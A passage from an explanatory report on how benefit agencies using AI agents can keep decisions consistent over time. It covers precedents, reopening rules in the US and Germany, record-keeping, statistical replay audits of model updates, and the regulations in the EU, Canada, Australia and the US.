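Testing the new version against the agency's own precedents takes less work. If officials have approved 200 precedents, the agency can run all of them through the new version before switching. If the new version contradicts nine, the board can decide in each case whether to keep the position, by changing the instructions, or openly abandon it. This test covers only recorded positions, so it misses departures from the old version's unwritten practices.

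A good notice might warn Ortiz's lawyer that the agency expects to accept fewer late appeals, but that only predicts how the system will behave. The agency would still owe Ortiz a reason for the decision in her case.

### People decided under the old approach

Suppose the agency has refused 40 people who had waited for a promised call, and then concludes that waiting for one is good cause. It has to decide whether to reopen their cases. Caputo warns against automatically setting aside every decision a faulty system has made, since that could affect millions of people, including many whose cases did not involve the fault. But he thinks doing so may be necessary if the system has systematically refused people who were entitled to benefits.

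The US Social Security Administration may reopen a decision for any reason within 12 months of notifying the person of its initial determination. After that it needs "good cause", which means new and important evidence, a clerical error in calculating the benefit, or a mistake that is plain from the evidence already in the file. It has up to four years to reopen on those grounds in its insurance programmes, and two years in Supplemental Security Income, which is for people with little money. A new interpretation of the law doesn't count as good cause. The agency may reopen a decision at any time if there was fraud.

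Under such rules, it matters why a new model version disagrees with an old decision. If the old version overlooked a phone record in the file, the agency may have good cause to reopen the case. If the new version interprets the law more generously, the claimant usually can't benefit from that after the first year. Claimants can ask the agency to reopen a case, but under a 1977 Supreme Court decision, *Califano v. Sanders*, they generally can't challenge a refusal in court unless they raise a constitutional claim.

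The 12-month rule is risky when agencies use AI. An agency could run last year's awards through a new version of its AI agent and reopen every award the new version would refuse. Many of the new decisions would be worse than the old ones, and the recipients may already have spent the money.

German law gives recipients more protection. An authority may withdraw an unlawful decision even after the time for challenging it has passed. But if the decision awarded money, the authority can't withdraw it to the extent that the recipient relied on it and that reliance deserves protection, as it normally does once the recipient has spent the money. People who gave false information don't get this protection. Lawful awards are safer, because the authority can revoke them only on specified grounds, which don't include a change of mind. If the office that paid for heat pumps in newer houses tightens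 its practice, the owners it has already paid keep their grants.

German law goes further for people wrongly refused social benefits. It requires the office to correct the decision and usually to pay up to four years of arrears. The table compares this with the American rules.

| Why the new answer differs | US Social Security | German social benefits |
|---|---|---|
| The old decision overlooked evidence and refused a benefit | The agency may correct it, at any time in the insurance programmes if the error is plain from the file | The office must correct it |
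| The agency now interprets the law more generously | It may reopen within 12 months | The office must correct the refusal if the old interpretation was wrong |
| The old decision was too generous | The agency may reopen within 12 months, or later with good cause | The office may withdraw it only if the recipient's reliance doesn't deserve protection |
| Both answers are lawful and the versions simply disagree | The agency may reopen within 12 months | The office has no duty to change it |

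German unemployment insurance is stricter about the second row. If settled case law has changed how the law is interpreted, the office corrects a final refusal only from the time the new case law became settled. Even so, in Germany, Ortiz would depend much less on her late appeal, because she could ask the office to re-examine the original refusal of benefits even after the deadline.

The German duty to correct wrongful refusals seems better suited to AI agents, because one faulty version of an agent can refuse many people in the same way, and most of them may never appeal.

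### Rules, chosen precedents or automatic ones

An agency can set up its system so that departures are rare, frequent or hardly noticeable. It could rely on written rules alone and let the system decide afresh any question they don't settle. It could have officials choose some decisions as precedents. Or it could automatically treat every decision as a precedent.

Suppose an agency decides 500 close cases a year, in which 50 questions come up ten times each. The AI agent answers each question correctly 60 per cent of the time, and the appeal board 80 per cent. The board takes three hours to rule on a question. In the automatic arrangement, the agent's first answer to each question binds the other nine cases.

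| Arrangement | Board's time | Wrong decisions expected | Chance that two like cases get different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | None | 200 | 48% |
| Precedents chosen by officials | 150 hours | 100 | None |
| Automatic precedents | None | 200 | None |

Automatic precedents give the agency consistency with little extra work, but the agent would still get about 20 of the 50 questions wrong, and each wrong answer would now apply to everyone who raised that question. Chosen precedents halve the number of mistakes because the board gives each question some attention. That advantage disappears if the board is no more accurate than the agent. The agency would then be paying for 150 hours of work to get consistency and an official who can answer for each position, which may still be worth having.

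The table leaves out the time needed to publish precedents, which a federal agency generally must do before using them against anyone. If removing personal details takes ten minutes per decision, it would take about eight hours for 50 chosen precedents and nearly 1,700 hours for 10,000 automatic ones.

When an agency changes its mind, a written rule is clear but can be slow to amend. If the board chooses which decisions become precedents, it can overrule one in a single decision. If every decision automatically becomes a precedent, the agency must overrule the bad one and also find every later decision that copied it. Departures are also easiest to miss under this automatic system, because each new decision becomes a precedent whether or not anyone has compared it with the old ones.

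The rules-only approach, which the Social Security Administration uses, works well for common questions that the agency can foresee. If many people are waiting for promised calls, the agency should write a rule for that situation. Chosen precedents are better for close cases that are too unusual to foresee but likely to come up again.

The agency can still store all its decisions without treating them as binding. Officials could use them to find questions that the agent has answered both ways, and the board could rule on those first. If ten people waited for a promised call, and six won their cases and four lost, the board should rule on promised calls before the agent decides an eleventh case.

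## How can an auditor check consistency over time?

An appeal board can rule on a conflict between two decisions only after somebody finds it. Comparing each new draft with past cases will catch some conflicts, but it won't tell the agency how many of last year's decisions its system would now reverse, or how many of those reversals come from a model update. An auditor can measure both by rerunning old cases through the system and changing one thing at a time, if the agency has kept the right records.

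### What to keep for each decision

Suppose an auditor asks in December whether the system would still accept Webb's appeal. The agency has his file and the letter it sent him. But the model's original input also included the agency's instructions, the text of the rule and the past cases the search returned that day. If any of these has changed since, the system could give a different answer in December even if the model is the same.

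| Record | What can go wrong in a replay without it |
|---|---|
| The input, exactly as the model received it | A corrected transcript or a late document changes the case |
| The exact model version and its settings | The auditor replays the case on a different model or at a different temperature |
| The agency's instructions and the text of the rule | The effect of a reworded instruction looks like a change in the model |
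| The retrieved cases, in order, with their outcomes | The search returns newer cases, or old ones with corrected outcomes |
| The output, including the factors and reasons | The auditor sees that the result changed but not where the two runs diverged |
| Human changes, with the name, date and reason | A referee's correction looks like the system's own decision |

The retrieved cases are the easiest to get wrong. By December, Webb's own case is in the case base, so a search for cases like his will probably return it first, along with its outcome, "accept". If the model copies that outcome, the system will look more consistent than it is. The auditor should therefore reuse the cases that the search originally returned. To test the search as well, the auditor needs a copy of the case base from the day of the decision.

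The agency should also record the model version named in the supplier's response, not just the one its software requested. Google's developer service has redirected requests for one Gemini version to its successor, so the two can differ.

A file of 20,000 tokens and a decision of 2,000 come to roughly 90,000 characters, so the text of 10,000 such cases would take up less than a gigabyte. Privacy is a bigger problem than storage, because these records contain people's medical letters and details of their family circumstances.

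Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, base their approach to records on English administrative law, under which courts look at the whole process behind a decision. They want agencies to document what people did as well as what the software did, from commissioning the system to investigating its effects. They think agencies often omit the human steps because nobody realises they will matter. An incomplete record can then lead an auditor to the wrong cause. If Webb's record contained only the final letter, an auditor might think the model wrote an acceptance that was in fact written by a referee.

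Cobbe and colleagues also warn against recording and disclosing everything, because doing so threatens privacy and can make the useful information hard to find. An agency could keep the full record under restricted access and, for everyday searches, use a short version that gives the factors, outcome and reason.

An auditor also has to know that nobody has altered the records. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a log format in which a digital fingerprint links each record to the one before. If someone later changed Webb's outcome, the fingerprints would no longer match, but they would not reveal a retrieved case that the software never logged. The proposal is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, and is not an adopted standard.

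### Rerunning the same files

In the first test, the auditor reruns the same model version on the same inputs with the same settings and counts the decisions that change. These changes come from run-to-run variation, so they provide a baseline for judging an update. The auditor has to do this while the old version is still available.

Next, the auditor runs the same inputs on the new model. Agencies may rewrite their instructions when they change models, so the auditor should test the new model with the old instructions before adding the new ones. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether the model or the instructions caused a decision to change.

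The figures below are invented. An agency replays 1,000 randomly chosen cases, of which the old version originally granted 600.

| | Old version, run again | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Grant to denial | 7 | 24 |
| Denial to grant | 5 | 6 |
| Total flips | 12 | 30 |
| Flip rate | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| 95% interval | 0.7% to 2.1% | 2.1% to 4.3% |

The interval allows for the fact that the 1,000 cases are only a sample. One common formula, the Wilson interval, is

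(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed rate, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. With p = 0.03 and n = 1,000, this gives about 2.1 to 4.3 per cent. In an office that decides 10,000 such cases a year, the update would change between about 210 and 430 decisions. Even if no case had flipped, the true rate could still be around 0.3 per cent.

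The new version produced 30 flips, 18 more than the plain rerun. Because both tests used the same cases, the auditor can compare the number of cases that flipped only on the rerun with the number that flipped only on the new version. The evidence is weakest if no case flipped in both tests, which makes the comparison 12 against 30. Even a split that uneven would arise by chance less than 1 per cent of the time. The update almost certainly added flips, although the difference between the totals doesn't identify which cases it affected.

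The direction of the flips matters too. McNemar's test, a standard method for before-and-after comparisons of the same cases, ignores the 970 decisions that stayed the same. If the update made the system neither stricter nor more generous, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

(24 − 6)² / (24 + 6) = 324 / 30 = 10.8.

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about 5 per cent of the time. For 30 coin tosses, the exact probability of a split at least as uneven as 24 to 6 is 0.0014, or about one in 700.

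Run-to-run variation doesn't explain such a split well. Two runs of the same version are interchangeable, so flips between them should go about equally in both directions, as the 7 and 5 do. But this holds only if the auditor didn't choose the cases by their outcome. If all 1,000 had originally been grants, every flip would have been from grant to denial, and McNemar's test would have shown a clear shift on the plain rerun too.

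The test also can't show that the new version is too strict, because the old version may have been too generous. Someone has to read the files to find out.

### Why the approval rate can hide the change

In the example, the new version grants 582 of the 1,000 cases instead of 600, so the approval rate falls from 60 to 58.2 per cent. An agency that only watched its monthly approval rate would probably miss this. Each month brings different claimants, and with 1,000 a month, the rate can easily move by four points between months by chance. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall of 1.8 points, the agency would need nearly 12,000 claimants before the update and as many after it. The replay needs far fewer because it compares the two versions' decisions on the same cases. If equal numbers of decisions flipped in each direction, the approval rate wouldn't change, and the agency couldn't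 detect the flips from it however many claimants it had.

### Changing the words, the facts and the precedents

In the third test, the auditor rewords each file without changing its facts, since Webb and Ortiz would describe the same events differently. A new version of Webb's account, for example, must still include the agency's promise to call.

Priest's study of bank complaints used several controls that an agency could copy. Two models rewrote the complaints, so that one model's habits would not be mistaken for an effect of the complainant's style. For one of the systems, Priest also put the three possible remedies in all six orders to check whether an option's position affected the choice. An agency whose instructions always list "accept" before "refuse" should test the reverse order.

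The auditor also has to check that the rewriting model kept the facts. Priest tested the two checking models on 100 texts with deliberate changes of fact, and counted a model as reliable only if it flagged at least 80 per cent of them. Software separately compared the dollar amounts and years, where small errors are easy to miss.

A system that refused everyone would pass the first three tests. In the fourth, the auditor therefore changes one relevant fact to confirm that the system responds. The auditor might lengthen Webb's delay from eight days to 18 months, or remove the agency's promise to call him. One of Priest's edits multiplied every amount in a complaint by ten. An official should write down the expected effect of each edit before the run, because any result is easy to justify afterwards.

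An auditor can run some of these checks without knowing the right answer. If the system accepts Webb's appeal when it is eight days late, it should also accept the same appeal when it is three days late. If it refuses the second, at least one of the two decisions is wrong, whatever "good cause" means.

The fifth test changes the recorded outcomes of the retrieved cases. Yao and colleagues designed their experiment so that an operator can run it as an audit with its own model, policy and case base. The agency would swap the outcomes on near-copies of its own borderline cases, then do the same for the cases its search returns.

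In some of the researchers' runs, the search tool returned no cases. Comparing these with the other runs separates the effect of the cases from any effect of the search. The auditor should work on a copy of the case base, so that a false outcome can't affect a real claimant.

The criteria for passing depend on how strongly the agency has bound its system to past decisions. If the system only has to consider them, swapping the outcome of a past decision may change some new decisions but shouldn't determine all of them. Under a presumption of consistency, swapping the outcome of a precedent that matches the new case in every relevant fact should change the draft or send the file to an official. Swapping the outcome of an irrelevant case should have no effect on the draft.

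An agent can pass this test and still make wrong decisions. When Yao and colleagues showed DeepSeek past cases whose outcomes matched the answer that human judges had agreed on, its agreement with the judges rose by 20.5 percentage points. It fell by 18.6 points when the outcomes contradicted that answer.

### Choosing the test cases

Most flips occur in close calls, and a random sample may contain too few of them. Suppose a tenth of an agency's cases are close calls, and an update flips 20 per cent of them and 1 per cent of the rest. A random sample of 1,000 cases would include about 100 close calls, so their estimated flip rate would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points. A sample of 500 close calls and 500 other cases would reduce the margin to 3.5 points.

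The auditor then has to correct for the extra close calls. About 105 of the 1,000 cases would flip, but 10.5 per cent is not the agency's flip rate. Weighting each group by its real share of the caseload gives

0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 1% = 2.9%.

Finding the close calls takes more than a few runs. Yao and colleagues selected 65 close calls using four runs of each case, but when they ran those 65 another 34 times each, only 24 still had an approval rate between 25 and 75 per cent. A request that a model approves 90 per cent of the time has about a one in three chance of getting a mixed result in four runs, so a selection based on four runs will always include some clear cases. An auditor could use 20 runs, or add cases that referees disagreed about. Those disagreements also help to find cases that are close for the new version but weren't for the old one.

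A test set becomes outdated when the law changes. Suppose the legislature extends the appeal period from 11 days to 14. An appeal filed on day 13 was late under the old rule but would be on time under the new one. If the auditor uses the new rule but still treats the recorded refusal as correct, the audit will penalise a system for applying the law properly. Each test case therefore needs a note of the rule in force when the agency decided it. The auditor can run the case under the old rule to compare model versions, and under the new one to check that the system adapts.

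Changes in the facts have a similar effect. Once the agency offers a chat service, cases from before it opened no longer represent the excuses people give. The agency could keep one fixed set of cases for comparing versions and a second set refreshed every few months. It should also hide part of each set from the staff who write the instructions, since they could otherwise tailor the instructions to those cases.

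The more kinds of case an auditor tests, the more likely one is to look alarming by chance. If an update has no effect, testing 20 kinds at the 5 per cent level produces one false alarm on average. Yao and colleagues use a correction that would require the most striking of 20 results to have a probability below 0.0025 (0.05 / 20). The probability of 0.0014 in the invented example would meet that standard. It also helps to fix the analysis in advance, as Priest and Yao's team did for their main tests. Priest ran the main analysis only once, on complaints set aside for the purpose, which removes the temptation to keep trying until the result looks good.

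### Which flips have a good reason?

To find out which of the 30 flips were due to chance, the auditor could run each case 20 more times on both versions. The 1,200 runs would cost $216 at 18 cents each. If the old version grants a case in 19 of 20 runs and the new version grants it in two, the system's treatment of that case has really changed. The original flip was probably chance if both versions grant the case about half the time.

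The auditor then compares the factors that each version recorded, and checks them against the file. Continuing the invented example, the results might be:

| What the auditor finds | Grant to denial | Denial to grant | Is the change justified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both versions give both answers | 6 | 5 | No, the answer depends on chance |
| The old version had misread the file | 3 | 1 | Yes, if the new decision is correct |
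| The new version has misread the file | 4 | 0 | No |
| Both found the same facts but consistently decide differently | 11 | 0 | Only if an official approved the change for a sufficient reason |

Nine of the 11 cases in the last row might involve people who waited for a promised call, an excuse the old version accepted and the new one doesn't. If the appeal board had already decided to abandon the practice and recorded why, the auditor can check the board's reason and count the nine as explained departures. Without such a decision, they are unexplained, even if the new version writes a persuasive justification for each or gives a reason when asked during the audit.

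The agency can then restore the old practice in its instructions, or ask the board whether to drop it. The 11 unstable cases also need a ruling, since those claimants' results depended on chance both before and after the update.

The auditor should count flips in the final decisions as well as in the drafts, because a referee's review may stop some of them from reaching claimants. If the new version drafts 24 new denials and referees reverse 20, the update has changed the drafts more than the agency's final decisions. If referees sign all 24, their review has not protected the claimants from the update.

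### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act has detailed rules on logging and monitoring, but they don't yet apply to benefit decisions. The Act, as adopted in 2024, treats AI that assesses eligibility for essential public benefits as high-risk. Such a system must log events automatically. The agency using it must monitor how it works and keep any logs it controls for at least six months.

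These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which include those for public benefits. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products.

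The six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short for checking consistency over time. Robles waited about 20 months for a hearing after filing his appeal, so an agency that kept its logs only for the minimum period would have deleted them before then. An agency should keep a decision's record for as long as anyone can challenge the decision or rely on it as a precedent.

The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to test a system for unintended bias before launch, monitor its outcomes on a schedule and document its decisions. Departments must also obtain and safeguard every released version of any proprietary software component. These copies would be ideal for rerunning old cases, but suppliers of closed models don't hand over their weights.

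The government has since updated the directive. Among other changes, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed to require departments to test systems for accuracy, record complaints, unexpected effects and each time staff override the system, and use those records to find and correct problems. The override records would be especially useful to an auditor because they show where staff and the system disagreed.

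Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the Canadian rules cover software that gives an officer a recommendation or a summary as well as software that makes the final decision, so they would cover a tool like Nevada's. A significant modification calls for a new impact assessment. Retraining a model doesn't count as significant if it has no significant effect on how the system works, but the guide sets no numerical threshold. A department would need something like the replay test to measure the effect, and would still have to decide whether a 3 per cent flip rate is significant.

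Canada also requires outside experts to review systems above the lowest impact level before launch. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* recommends giving reviewers the audit trails and says their report should name the model version. It suggests allowing one to three months for a review. Google replaced Gemini 3.7 Flash after eight weeks, so the version reviewed could be replaced before the department publishes the review.

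The Australian Government's *Statement 30* comes closest to the replay test. It says agencies "should" test for new faults after a change, and suggests either running two versions on historical data or using both at once in a real setting and comparing the results. For benefit decisions, the historical comparison is better, because a live trial could give two people with similar cases different answers just to collect data.

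REI Systems' *Governing Agentic AI*, a blog post from a technology supplier, describes US federal policy as centred on M-25-21, a memorandum the White House budget office issued in April 2025. The memorandum requires federal agencies to test high-impact AI before using it and to monitor it afterwards. It doesn't bind state agencies such as Nevada's.

State and local agencies can use voluntary guidance such as the *Responsible Agentic AI Playbook* (Cressman, 2026). The Urban Institute, a research organisation in Washington, published it for people who build AI agents for non-experts to use. Its four principles are to define a clear purpose and measure success, provide oversight and ownership, minimise known risks, and create an accessible audit trail. A federal website for family-assistance programmes recommends the playbook to agencies that are working out where human review remains essential.

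Cressman accepts that small teams may not be able to meet every goal. They should start with the goals that matter most for their own system's risks, document what they have left out and why, and plan to fill the gaps. An agency that wants to check consistency should start with the decision records. It can postpone the tests for a year and still run most of them on old cases, but without records it can't reconstruct the model's input when it accepted Webb's appeal.
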